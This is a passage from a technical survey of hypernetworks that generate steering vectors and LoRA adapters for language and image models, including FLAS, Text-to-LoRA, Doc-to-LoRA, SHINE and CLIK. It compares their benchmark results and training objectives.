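HyperTransport matched LinEAS on concept fidelity, so the difference lies in input fidelity. On DMD2, LinEAS lowered it by 0.036 compared with no steering, and HyperTransport lowered it by 0.051, so the extra damage is modest but not negligible. In exchange, a new intervention took 0.26 seconds instead of 936. (If the user supplies only a short phrase, a language model first has to expand it into 32 sentences. This takes up to 2 seconds, longer than the hypernetwork itself.)

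These scores come from the same family of models that supplies the hypernetwork's input, and CLIP scores don't always agree with human perception. Maiorca and colleagues therefore ran a study in which 19 people compared HyperTransport with prompting. Participants first judged whether individual images were faithful to their prompts, and rated 54.7% of the images from prompting as faithful, against 41.8% of those from HyperTransport. They then chose which image in a pair showed the concept better. Of 285 responses, 95 favoured HyperTransport, 40 favoured prompting, and 150 chose both or neither. When both images in a pair were faithful, participants chose HyperTransport's image in 30 of the 41 responses that picked a single image.

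More than half of the responses expressed no preference. The rest chose HyperTransport about twice as often as prompting for showing the concept, but prompting preserved the content better. The prompting method only appended the concept's name to the prompt, with no attempt to find better wording.

Prompting was stronger on FLUX.2 [klein], a newer generator that builds an image in four steps. Its concept fidelity on held-out concepts was 0.271, against 0.267 for HyperTransport and 0.269 for LinEAS. HyperTransport's input fidelity was again about 0.02 lower than LinEAS's, even though HyperTransport applied the same scales and shifts at all four steps.

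HyperTransport keeps a clear advantage over prompting in controlling a style's strength, because naming a style in the prompt mostly just turns it on. Maiorca and colleagues requested styles at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, either in the prompt or through the dial λ. The rank correlation between requested and measured strength was 0.89 with the dial and 0.37 with prompting on FLUX.2 [klein], and 0.98 and 0.27 on DMD2.

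Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, users can supply a reference picture instead of a description. The hypernetwork was trained only on text, but on DMD2 it reached a concept fidelity of 0.257 from pictures, compared with 0.280 from text, with no loss of input fidelity. It applies the same scales and shifts at every location in the image, which works for styles, palettes and settings, but it can't change one object without changing the rest.

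### FLAS: a separate path for each token

HyperSteer computes one displacement and adds it at every token. FLAS (flow-based activation steering), the method that Jin and colleagues introduced, computes a displacement for each token separately and in several steps. Its network outputs a velocity v(h, t, c), the direction and speed at which activation h should move at time t for concept c. The activation follows

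dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

from time 0 to time T, and a larger T means stronger steering. To approximate this path, FLAS takes N = 3 steps of Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant within each step:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

If the velocity were the same everywhere, the steps would add up to T · v, which is an ordinary steering vector with strength T. FLAS can do more because the velocity depends on the current activation. Suppose an activation is a single number and v = 3 − h, so the activation is pulled towards 3. With T = 2 and three steps, each step moves it by two thirds of the velocity. Starting from 0, it goes to 2, then 2.67, then 2.89. An activation already at 3 stays there, whereas a fixed vector long enough to take 0 to 3 would push it to 6. A single step with T = 2 would also overshoot, from 0 to 6. A network trained with one step could learn to compensate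 for that, so only an experiment can show whether several steps help.

The network is a single block, about as complex as one transformer layer. A frozen copy of the base model's embedding and first two layers encodes the concept description. The block adds an encoding of the time t to the activations, then applies cross-attention, self-attention over the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network. In the cross-attention, the queries come from the activations and the keys and values come from the concept text, the reverse of HyperSteer. The velocity is the block's output minus its input. The block has 97.6 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B one, less than 4% of the size of HyperSteer.

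Jin and colleagues trained the network with the language-modelling loss and drew T at random between 0.5 and 2 so that it learned to work at many strengths. They also penalized the network when its velocities for different concepts pointed in similar directions. Removing this penalty lowered the held-out score on the 2B model by 0.083. At test time they used T = 2 for every concept, which avoids having to search for a strength for each one.

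On held-out concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091, and HyperSteer 0.608 and 0.934. On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS scored only slightly higher on held-in concepts, at 1.025.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because AxBench's held-out concepts are not public. Jin and colleagues chose their own 100 and copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers. They estimated that using a sample of 100 concepts could shift their method's score on the 2B model by about 0.04 in either direction, and its score on a set of 500 was 1.003. The method's lead over prompting on the 2B model is far too big for sampling to explain, but on the 9B model the lead is only 0.022, so the two are effectively tied.

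Varying the number of steps on the 2B model gave these held-out scores:

| Steps N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.837 | 0.970 | 1.015 | 0.981 | 1.011 | 1.020 |

The second and third steps help, but further steps make no significant difference. With ten steps, the learned paths are visibly curved. They start in a direction that all concepts share, then bend towards a region specific to each concept.

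With a single step, FLAS already beats HyperSteer by 0.229, so more than half of its total lead of 0.407 doesn't come from taking several steps. That part of the lead probably comes partly from changing different tokens' activations in different ways. The average cosine similarity between FLAS's displacements at different token positions was 0.29, compared with 1 for an ordinary steering vector, which is the same at every position.

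*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, was less favourable. It compared 23 methods, including HyperSteer and FLAS, on the same two Gemma models, and measured both how strongly each method expressed the concept and its side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks and other properties. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. On the 2B model with English prompts, FLAS raised the concept score by 1.06 and prompting raised it by 0.96, but FLAS lowered the relevance of the responses to the instruction by 0.67, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

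Yang and colleagues also gave the 2B model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of the overall improvement it had shown in English, while HyperSteer kept 57% and FLAS 43%. With FLAS, the gain in the concept score fell from 1.06 to 0.47. With HyperSteer, the concept was as strong as in English, but relevance and fluency deteriorated more than twice as much. Both networks had trained on only 500 concepts instead of about 16,000, which probably put them at a disadvantage, but training on more concepts might not fix the problem with other languages.

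### Interventions to store and interventions to recompute

HyperTransport's output depends only on the concept, so a user can run the hypernetwork once, save the scales and shifts, and reuse them without it. The same is true of HyperSteer when it receives only the steering prompt. *VISTA* stores one vector per person, which the model adds at layer 10 for every token. On the World Values Survey, adding the vector predicted people's remaining answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than putting about 130 of their known answers in the prompt, and the model did not have to process those answers again for every query.

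HyperSteer with cross-attention has nothing comparable to store, because its vector depends on the user's prompt as well. It must run again for each new prompt, though not for each generated token. FLAS needs the current activation, so it runs three times for every token. Jin and colleagues measured the delays on Gemma-2-2B with one A100 GPU:

| Method | Processing the prompt (ms) | Each generated token (ms) | Trained network in memory |
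| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | none |
| Stored vector | 35.9 | 34.5 | none |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 124.1 | 34.8 | 2.62 billion parameters |
| FLAS, three steps | 55.1 | 51.8 | 97.6 million parameters |

FLAS starts faster than HyperSteer but falls behind after about four tokens. By these figures, a 128-token response would take 4.4 seconds without steering, 4.6 with HyperSteer and 6.7 with FLAS. Jin and colleagues expect optimized code to roughly halve the extra time per token. Stored vectors add almost no time and need little storage. Vectors for all 16,000 AxBench concepts would contain about 37 million numbers, fewer than the FLAS network has parameters.

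Stored interventions are also easier to check. An engineer can try a saved vector on many prompts, adjust its strength and discard it if it does harm. A network that runs again for every prompt produces a new, untested intervention each time.

However, recomputing can give better results. FLAS and HyperSteer with cross-attention can steer in different directions for different questions, so they avoid the limit that Robertson and colleagues found for fixed vectors. This is consistent with the two methods' higher scores.

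A hypernetwork cannot achieve a lower loss than the best intervention for a target if both belong to the same intervention family. But a network that produces a new vector for each prompt belongs to a larger family than a single fixed vector, so it can beat even the best fixed vector. HyperSteer's lead over ReFT-r1 is therefore not evidence that a hypernetwork finds better vectors than an optimizer does. Comparing HyperTransport with LinEAS is cleaner because both use the same intervention family.

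A separate hypernetwork may be unnecessary if the model has to take the concept into account on every input anyway. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained a single LoRA adapter on preference pairs from thousands of AxBench concepts. The model uses the same adapter for every concept and receives the concept in its context. On held-out concepts, the adapter scored 1.51 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.05 for prompting in the same experiments. Sun and colleagues reported 0.762 for prompting on that model, so the 1.51 isn't comparable with FLAS's 1.015. The adapter also made responses less relevant, with an instruction score of 1.47 compared with 1.77 for prompting.

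## Networks that output weight adapters

A steering vector for one layer of the language model Mistral-7B contains 4,096 numbers. A LoRA adapter for the same model contains millions, because it usually changes several matrices in each of the 32 layers. Much of the work on generating adapters is therefore about how a network of reasonable size can output that many numbers.

### Millions of numbers from one network

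For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, an adapter of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) numbers. A common choice is to adapt only the query and value matrices in each attention layer. In Mistral-7B, the query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the value matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. At rank 8, that makes

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 106,496

numbers per layer and 3.4 million for the whole model, 832 times as many as the steering vector. Adapting all seven large matrices in each layer takes 21 million.

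The largest part of the hypernetwork is its final layer, the output head, which has one weight connecting each number in the last hidden layer to each output number. If the last hidden layer has 512 numbers, a head that outputs the whole adapter at once needs 512 × 3,407,872 ≈ 1.7 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Mistral-7B itself has.

Sharing one head across all layers, as HyperTransport does with its decoder, and outputting one layer's update at a time shrinks the head by a factor of 32, to 512 × 106,496 ≈ 54.5 million weights. But the head is linear, so every update, whatever the task or layer, is a constant plus a combination of the same 512 patterns.

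*From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) instead uses a separate two-layer head for each layer of the language model and shares each head only between that layer's query and value matrices.

### Text-to-LoRA: an adapter from a task description

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) used a shared head to turn a short description of a task into an adapter, keeping the main model frozen throughout. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already generated a different kind of add-on module from descriptions, but only after fine-tuning the main model on all the training tasks.

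A frozen text-embedding model first encodes the description. The hypernetwork receives this embedding together with two learned ones, for the layer and for the type of matrix (query or value). It is an ordinary feed-forward network. Charakorn and colleagues note that most of its parameters are in the output layer, so they tried three versions with different amounts of output per input. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* gives their sizes. The number of inputs in the table is for the query and value matrices of Mistral-7B at rank 8:

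| Version | Output for each input | Inputs per adapter | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | A and B for one matrix | 64 | 55 million |
| M | either A or B | 128 | 34 million |
| S | one row of A or one column of B | 1,024 | 5 million |

All the inputs go through the network in one batch, so even the smallest version produces a complete adapter in a single pass.

The training data came from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of text tasks with written instructions. Charakorn and colleagues removed ten datasets that overlapped with the test benchmarks and held out eleven more, which left 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each. In the more successful of two training methods, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from a task description and is trained to make the adapted model give the correct answers for that task.

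They tested it on ten benchmarks that were not among the training tasks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain science questions, BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and PIQA tests physical common sense. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word refers to. GSM8K consists of mathematics word problems, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python programs. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary of the work, gives the average accuracies in percent. The second column leaves out GSM8K and HumanEval:

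| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| A separate adapter trained on each benchmark | – | 75.8 |

On the eight benchmarks, Text-to-LoRA achieved 88% of the improvement that separate adapters achieved, without any training data from the benchmarks. The multi-task adapter achieved 75% with the same weights for every task, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on tailoring the adapter to the task. It may come from general practice at following instructions and answering in the expected form.

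An outside replication found an even smaller benefit from tailoring. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 66.4 for Text-to-LoRA on the ten benchmarks and 65.4 for a multi-task adapter. The difference was not statistically significant, although a test on ten benchmarks can only detect fairly large and consistent differences. In the same results, about 70% of the separate adapters' advantage over Text-to-LoRA comes from HellaSwag, where the separate adapter scored 87.9 and Text-to-LoRA scored 64.9. Text-to-LoRA scored higher than the separate adapters on WinoGrande and MBPP.

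Some tailoring does take place. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork descriptions that didn't match the benchmark, the resulting adapters performed worse. But it seems to require far fewer numbers than a full adapter contains. Abdalla and colleagues trained one A and one B for each adapted matrix and used them for every task. Their hypernetwork outputs only r scaling factors z for each pair, so the update is

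ΔW = B diag(z) A

where diag(z) is a matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At rank 8, this makes 8 × 2 × 32 = 512 numbers per task instead of 3.4 million. The average score was 65.9, only half a point below Text-to-LoRA, and the whole system had 4.2 million trainable parameters instead of 110 million.

They also trained both methods on questions and answers from country-specific Reddit forums and tested them on multiple-choice questions about national cultures. For countries outside the training data, the version with 512 numbers scored 67.8% and Text-to-LoRA 63.6%. A small intervention family can evidently be an advantage when the target is a style or a type of task, perhaps because it leaves less room for overfitting.

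### Doc-to-LoRA: storing a document

An adapter generated from a task description mostly has to bring out abilities the model already has, but one generated from a document may also have to store names, dates and numbers the model has never seen. A single embedding of the whole document would lose most of these details, so the hypernetwork in Doc-to-LoRA takes the activations of every token as input.

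Charakorn and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B-IT as the main model. For layer l, the procedure is:

1. The frozen model reads the document, which gives one activation per token at every layer. Let Z be the activations that enter layer l.
2. The hypernetwork has r learned query vectors, which are the same for every document. Each one collects information from Z by cross-attention, with the keys and values computed from Z. The result is r vectors u₁, …, u_r, however long the document is.
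3. Two output heads belonging to layer l convert each u_k into a row a_k of the matrix A and a column b_k of the matrix B.
4. The layer's weight matrix W becomes W + αBA, where α is a learned strength for that layer.

The full version repeats the cross-attention in step 2 eight times. This way of condensing an input of any length into a fixed number of vectors comes from the Perceiver architecture. The cross-attention network is the same for every layer of the language model, while the output heads are separate.

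The number of queries equals the rank because each query supplies one rank-1 piece of the update. Multiplying out BA and applying it to an incoming activation h gives

BAh = Σ_k (a_k · h) b_k

Each piece adds the vector b_k in proportion to how strongly h points along a_k. One piece might respond to activations about a company's founding and make the model more likely to output the right year. In practice, each fact is probably spread over several pieces and layers.

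Charakorn and colleagues adapted only the down projection, the last matrix in each layer's feed-forward part. In Gemma-2-2B this matrix has 9,216 inputs and 2,304 outputs, so a rank-8 adapter for all 26 layers has about 2.4 million parameters. The hypernetwork that generates the adapter has 309 million.

Eight rank-1 pieces per layer may be too few for a long document. The method therefore splits long documents into K chunks, generates an adapter for each, and joins them along the rank dimension. It stacks the A matrices on top of each other and places the B matrices side by side. Three chunks at rank 8 give an adapter of rank 24. Multiplying the joined matrices gives

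BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

so joining the adapters is the same as adding up their weight changes. The adapter's capacity grows with the document, and the hypernetwork's output stays the same size. However, the hypernetwork never processes two chunks together. If an answer depends on facts from different chunks, the main model has to combine them when it answers.

The training objective is context distillation, averaged over many documents:

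min_φ E_(c, D_c) E_(x, y)∈D_c [ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H_φ(c)}(y | x) ) ]

Here c is a document, and D_c is its set of generated questions x and answers y. The inner part is the same loss as for a single document, except that the student uses the generated adapter H_φ(c) instead of one fitted to c. The outer average is over all training documents. With ten questions for each of millions of documents, the hypernetwork trained on far more questions than anyone would generate for a single document.

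On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score that the model achieves with the passage in its prompt. Generating an adapter took less than a second and less than 2 GB of extra memory. Context distillation with generated questions scored lower and needed more than 40 GB of extra memory. The test passages were new to the hypernetwork, but its training data included other passages and questions from SQuAD.

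The longest training example had 2,344 tokens. Charakorn and colleagues also tested the method on much longer documents, of up to 32,000 tokens. These are the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, where answering a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. Scores are again relative to the model with the documents in its prompt:

| Method | Relative score | Seconds per document | Extra memory (GB) |
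| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.901 | 40.2 | 7.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.857 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.844 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 465 | 59.9 |
| Distillation, 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 72.5 | 79.4 |

The two Doc-to-LoRA rows use the same network and differ only in the order of computation, which trades memory for speed. The small difference in their scores comes from rounding. Doc-to-LoRA was over 2,000 times faster than distillation with 25 questions and still scored 0.11 higher. The comparison is a little unfair to distillation, which had to use shortened documents because the teacher model performed worse on the full ones. Even so, the hypernetwork clearly beats per-instance optimization within any time a user would wait for an answer.

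### Reading one layer or all of them

In Doc-to-LoRA, the update for layer 5 depends only on the activations entering layer 5, so the hypernetwork can't take into account the document's activations in layer 20 or the update it will generate for layer 20. Three other methods make different choices about where to read the document and whether to generate the layers' updates together.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, also worked one layer at a time, but without attention. If h₁, …, h_M are the activations of the text's M tokens, the update for a layer is

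ΔW = P₁ · norm( P₂ (Σ_m h_m h_mᵀ) Q₁ ) · Q₂

where P₁, P₂, Q₁ and Q₂ are matrices that the training adjusts separately for every layer. The sum in the middle has the same size for a text of any length, and a new passage simply adds more terms to it. This suits conversations, which grow over time. The function norm keeps the 128 directions in which the inner matrix stretches its input most and sets all 128 stretching factors to 1. Without normalization, the updates either shrank activations to almost nothing or made them enormous, and training became unstable.

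This generator has about 500 million parameters and outputs an adapter of 32 million numbers. P₁ and Q₂ are the same for all texts, so only the inner part of the adapter depends on the text. Chen and colleagues tested it on conversations of about 2,500 tokens, with questions about what the participants had said. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 8.1 without the conversation, 40.2 with the generated adapter and 66.0 with the conversation in its prompt. Using the adapter took a quarter of the computation per answer that including the conversation did, but lost much of the information.

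On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, the method scored 31.5 with 32,000 tokens of articles, compared with 19.5 for a fine-tuned model. That model had trained only on questions about other articles, so the result shows that the adapter stores some of the content but gives little evidence about whether it beats fine-tuning. In most cases, the generated adapter also outperformed a second baseline, which was trained on the test articles, especially with less than 8,000 tokens of text.

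*SHINE* changes both how the document is read and how the adapter is generated. The main model, Qwen3-8B, reads the document with an extra LoRA adapter used only for reading. A set of 148 learned "memory" tokens follows the document and collects information from it. *SHINE* generates the new adapter from the activations of these tokens at all 36 layers.

The number 148 follows from the size of the adapter. A rank-r adapter needs rD numbers per layer, where D is the total number of inputs and outputs of the matrices in that layer. The number of memory tokens is therefore rD/H, rounded up, where H is the length of an activation. For Qwen3-8B at rank 8, this is 8 × 75,776 / 4,096 = 148. The memory activations then contain exactly as many numbers as the adapter, 21.8 million. After some further processing, *SHINE* cuts them into pieces and reshapes these into the matrices A and B. It needs no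 output head, and so avoids the problem that Text-to-LoRA's shared head was meant to solve.

A small transformer processes the activations further by alternating between attention across layers, which combines each memory token's activations from different layers, and attention within a layer, which combines the activations of different tokens. Attention across layers lets information pass from deep layers back to shallow ones. The design allows this because, in ordinary training, the update to a shallow layer also depends on the layers above it. One round of both kinds of attention compares about 1 million pairs of activations, while full attention over all 36 × 148 activations would compare 28 million.

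On a test with 15 questions about each passage, the model with *SHINE*'s adapter scored 55.6 on F1, a 0–100 measure of word overlap with the correct answers. Without an adapter, the model scored 23.2 with no passage and 69.4 with the passage in its prompt. Fine-tuning a separate rank-8 adapter on five generated conversations per passage reached 33.0 and took 29.3 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for *SHINE*. The advantage of *SHINE*'s adapter shrank as the conversation went on.

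*SHINE* also outperformed Generative Adapter on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, by 59.0 to 40.8, but Generative Adapter was ahead on SQuAD by 70.3 to 63.6. On 2WikiMultihopQA, *SHINE* scored 60.2, compared with 48.7 for the model with the text in its prompt. An adapter can't contain more about a text than the text itself, so *SHINE* probably scored higher because training on question-answering data also taught it the expected style of answer.

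*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the main model frozen during reading, as Doc-to-LoRA does, but gives the hypernetwork access to all layers. Its method, CLIK, averages each token's activations across all layers using learned weights. This worked better than using only the last layer, only a middle layer or an unweighted average. The hypernetwork divides the adapter into pieces of 16 × 512 numbers, with 72 pieces for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B. Each piece starts as a learned embedding of its position. Twelve transformer blocks then pass information between these embeddings, both within and across the model's layers, and add information from the document through cross-attention.

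| Method | Model that reads the text | What determines a layer's update | Numbers per adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative Adapter | frozen | activations entering that layer | 32 million |
| Doc-to-LoRA | frozen | activations entering that layer | 2.4 million per chunk |
| SHINE | with an extra trained adapter | memory tokens from all layers | 21.8 million |
| CLIK | frozen | average over all layers | 21.2 million |

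### Comparing the designs on equal terms

The published scores for these methods come from different main models, training data and adapter sizes. Zhong and colleagues therefore retrained Doc-to-LoRA and *SHINE* on the same data as CLIK, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the main model and the same rank-16 adapters. The training texts were general web pages with generated questions and long answers. At test time, an instruction told the model to output only the answer. These are F1 scores for SQuAD, HotpotQA and the average of six datasets:

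| Method | Hypernetwork parameters | Training GPU-hours | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No document | – | – | 15.1 | 20.7 | 16.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.89 billion | 13,000 | 29.6 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| SHINE | 0.48 billion | 13,600 | 35.2 | 22.2 | 21.2 |
| SHINE, enlarged | 1.00 billion | 23,700 | 39.8 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| CLIK, half size | 0.51 billion | 23,500 | 35.4 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
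| CLIK | 1.01 billion | 39,100 | 46.3 | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Document in the prompt | – | – | 71.1 | 65.2 | 50.4 |

Doc-to-LoRA's average is lower than that of the model with no document, even though it scored 82.5% on SQuAD in the original experiments. Much of the discrepancy arises because its adapters made the model give long answers despite the instruction. F1 combines recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response, with precision, the share of the response's words that belong to the correct answer. On SQuAD, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA had a recall of 79.1 but a precision of only 20.2, while CLIK had a recall of 81.7 and a precision of 39.4. On ROPES, which tests reasoning from background information, Doc-to-LoRA had a higher recall than CLIK, at 90.3 compared with 79.2.

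So CLIK's lead over Doc-to-LoRA mostly reflects shorter answers, with little sign that its adapters store more of the document. (Recall has the opposite bias, since a long answer is more likely to include the right words.) Losing the ability to follow a simple instruction is still a defect in an adapter. The original Doc-to-LoRA probably avoided it because its training data included datasets with short answers. Charakorn and colleagues raised the same issue about Generative Adapter, which got high F1 scores by answering briefly, although its recall was low.

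CLIK's lead over *SHINE* is harder to explain away. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to CLIK's architecture, because CLIK also wins when both hypernetworks have about a billion parameters. But CLIK uses its parameters more intensively, and at that size it took 65% more GPU-hours to train. With equal compute, the enlarged *SHINE* slightly outperformed the half-size CLIK, 25.3 to 23.7. The two methods also had different training losses.

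Both methods that generate the layers jointly did better than Doc-to-LoRA, and enlarging Doc-to-LoRA to a billion parameters barely changed its average. These results suggest that joint generation helps, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. A cleaner test would remove only the attention across layers from CLIK.

CLIK adapts three matrices in each layer's feed-forward part. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly all the variation between documents was in the B matrix of the adapter for one of them, the down projection. That adapter's A matrix and the updates to the other two matrices hardly varied. They then trained CLIK-B, which generates only this B matrix and shares everything else between documents. It outputs 1.47 million numbers instead of 21.2 million.

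CLIK-B averaged 26.4, below the full CLIK but above every other method in the comparison, including the enlarged *SHINE*. It also took the least compute to train (10,300 GPU-hours), so it is stronger evidence for CLIK's design than the full version is. It scored only 2.1 points below the full CLIK on SQuAD, but 4.7 points below it on HotpotQA, where answers depend on several facts.

These results are consistent with those for task descriptions. Abdalla and colleagues needed only 512 numbers per task to come close to Text-to-LoRA, while a document seems to need a million or more. In both cases, most of a LoRA adapter can be the same for every target, so a hypernetwork has to generate fewer numbers than a full adapter contains.

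### Adapters for agent skills

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps and often rely on skills, which are written instructions for a type of task. The agent's software inserts these instructions into the prompt at every step. Turning a skill into an adapter removes this repeated text. *LatentSkill* (2026) does this with *SHINE*'s architecture. Its training used about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then 737 recordings of a stronger model completing tasks.

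In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Qwen3-8B with generated adapters completed 69.4% of the tasks in unfamiliar settings. With the same skills in its prompt, it completed 56.0%. With a separate adapter trained for each skill, it completed 50.0%, probably because the 237 ALFWorld recordings were split among five skills, which left each adapter few examples to learn from. The hypernetwork could learn from all the recordings together. Its training data included these five skills, so this experiment didn't test it on skills it had never seen.

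*Parametric Skills* (2026) also starts from a hypernetwork pretrained in the same way as *SHINE*, and adds three stages of training. In the first, the adapted model has to reproduce the skill's text from the adapter alone. In the second, it learns to solve tasks with the skill, and in the third it does the same inside the software that coding agents use. *vSFT* generates adapters while an agent is working. A supervisor comments on the agent's performance in plain language, and the hypernetwork turns the comments into repeated updates to the agent's weights.

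## What the network is trained to match

Most of the hypernetworks described so far learned from a loss on the frozen model's activations or outputs. This is end-to-end training, because the error signal travels from the adapted model back into the hypernetwork. The alternative is regression. Someone first optimizes an intervention for each training target, then trains the hypernetwork to reproduce the stored results by minimizing

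E_c ‖H_φ(c) − θ\*(c)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and θ\*(c) is whatever the per-target optimizer found. The main model plays no part in this second step.

End-to-end training needs no stored interventions, but it does need the main model at every step. With θ = H_φ(c), the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φ = (∂θ/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂θ

The factor ∂θ/∂φ involves only the hypernetwork. Computing ∂L/∂θ, which measures how the loss changes with each number in the intervention, takes a forward and a backward pass through the main model.

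In the earlier straight-line example, the two methods are identical because the loss (θ − c²)² is the squared distance to the best solution. In a real model, some errors matter much more than others. Suppose an intervention has two numbers and the loss is 100(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)². An error of 0.1 in θ₁ adds 1 to the loss, while the same error in θ₂ adds only 0.01, but regression penalizes both equally. A hypernetwork that can't match every number exactly may use its capacity on numbers that hardly affect the model.

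### Why regression on LoRA factors can fail

LoRA adapters cause a more serious problem. A rank-1 adapter consists of a column b and a row a, and the weight update is their product ba. The pair (−b, −a) gives the same update because the minus signs cancel. If the training data contain (b, a) for half the examples of a task and (−b, −a) for the other half, the best prediction under squared error is their average, (0, 0), which leaves the weights unchanged.

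Let s be the sum of the squared entries of b and a. Outputting zeros gives an error of s on every example. Outputting (b, a) gives an error of 0 on the half of the examples whose target is (b, a) and 4s on the half whose target is (−b, −a), so the average is 2s. A useless adapter therefore has a lower regression error than a perfect one. Training can also lead to near-zero outputs when two similar tasks have factors with opposite signs, because a smooth network's output has to pass near zero to get from one to the other.

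Flipping signs is only one case. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so every adapter has infinitely many factor pairs. If one run finds (b, a) and another finds (10b, a/10), the average is (5.5b, 0.55a), and its product is about three times too strong. At rank 2, two runs may find the same two pieces in opposite order. Averaging them gives

½(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂) = ½(b₁a₁ + b₂a₂) + ½(b₁a₂ + b₂a₁)

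which is half the correct update plus two unwanted cross terms.

*GPart* (2026) points out that adapters trained from different random seeds will generally have different factors even when their weight updates are identical. *LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the adapter for one representative task with 111 others in a library for the language model FLAN-T5-large. Tasks with similar descriptions tended to have similar products BA, but the similarity of their factors was almost uncorrelated with the similarity of their descriptions. A network that has to predict factors from descriptions would have little to generalize from in such a library.

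### Removing the ambiguity

One solution is to compare products, as Huang and colleagues do with two losses on the full update ΔW = BA. The first loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the generated and fitted updates, so it ignores their overall size. The second compares their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions.

Comparing products need not mean computing the full matrices. The sum of the entry-by-entry products of BA and B′A′ equals

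trace[(BᵀB′)(A′Aᵀ)]

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Both matrices in round brackets are only r × r. At rank 8, the comparison therefore uses 8 × 8 matrices, even if the full update has 16.8 million entries.

Huang and colleagues compared their losses with an ordinary reconstruction loss, using the same decoder. Their losses raised average accuracy from 95.2% to 96.0% on seven tasks from the training set, and from 36.6% to 40.2% on unseen tasks. The training tasks left little room for a difference, because a single average of all the adapters already scored 95.8% on them. On the unseen tasks, the model without any adapter scored 34.7%, so matching products increased the improvement over that baseline from about 2 points to 5.5.

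The direction loss is essential. With only the singular-value loss, accuracy on the training tasks fell to 36.9%, about the same as with no adapter, since the generated updates could have the right strengths but point in arbitrary directions.

A second solution is to rewrite every adapter in a standard form before training. *W2T* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition, which writes ΔW as a sum of rank-1 pieces with perpendicular directions, ordered by strength. This removes the ambiguity in scale and order but not in sign, so regression also needs a fixed rule for choosing the sign of each piece. *GPart* replaces the two factors with a single list of numbers and a fixed linear map to the weights, chosen so that different lists give different updates.

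Another option is to start every per-target optimization from the same point. Suppose the adapter is two numbers, b and a, whose product should be 1. Gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5) leads to (1, 1), while starting from (−0.5, −0.5) leads to (−1, −1). A common start makes all the runs reach solutions with the same signs. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero and A random, so a common start means using the same random A for every target.

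A standard form only helps when two runs produce the same update written in different ways. Two runs may also produce different updates that work equally well, and the average of two good updates may not be good. Starting the runs from the same point reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

End-to-end training avoids both problems. The task loss depends only on the adapted model's behavior, so (b, a) and (−b, −a) have the same loss and the hypernetwork can learn to produce either. An adapter of zeros has a high loss because it leaves the model unchanged.

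### The cost of fitted targets

Regression also requires someone to fit all the training interventions. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HyperDreamBooth*, trained a hypernetwork to personalize the image generator Stable Diffusion from one photo of a face. The per-target method is DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the generator on a few photos of a subject so that it can depict the subject in new scenes and styles. Their hypernetwork outputs a compressed rank-1 adapter of about 30,000 numbers, and its training loss combines both signals:

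α ‖D(x + ε, p) − x‖² + β ‖θ̂ − θ‖²

The first term is end-to-end and measures how well the generator D, with the predicted adapter installed, recovers the photo x from a noisy copy x + ε, given the prompt p, "a [V] face". The second term compares the predicted adapter θ̂ with one fitted to the same photo.

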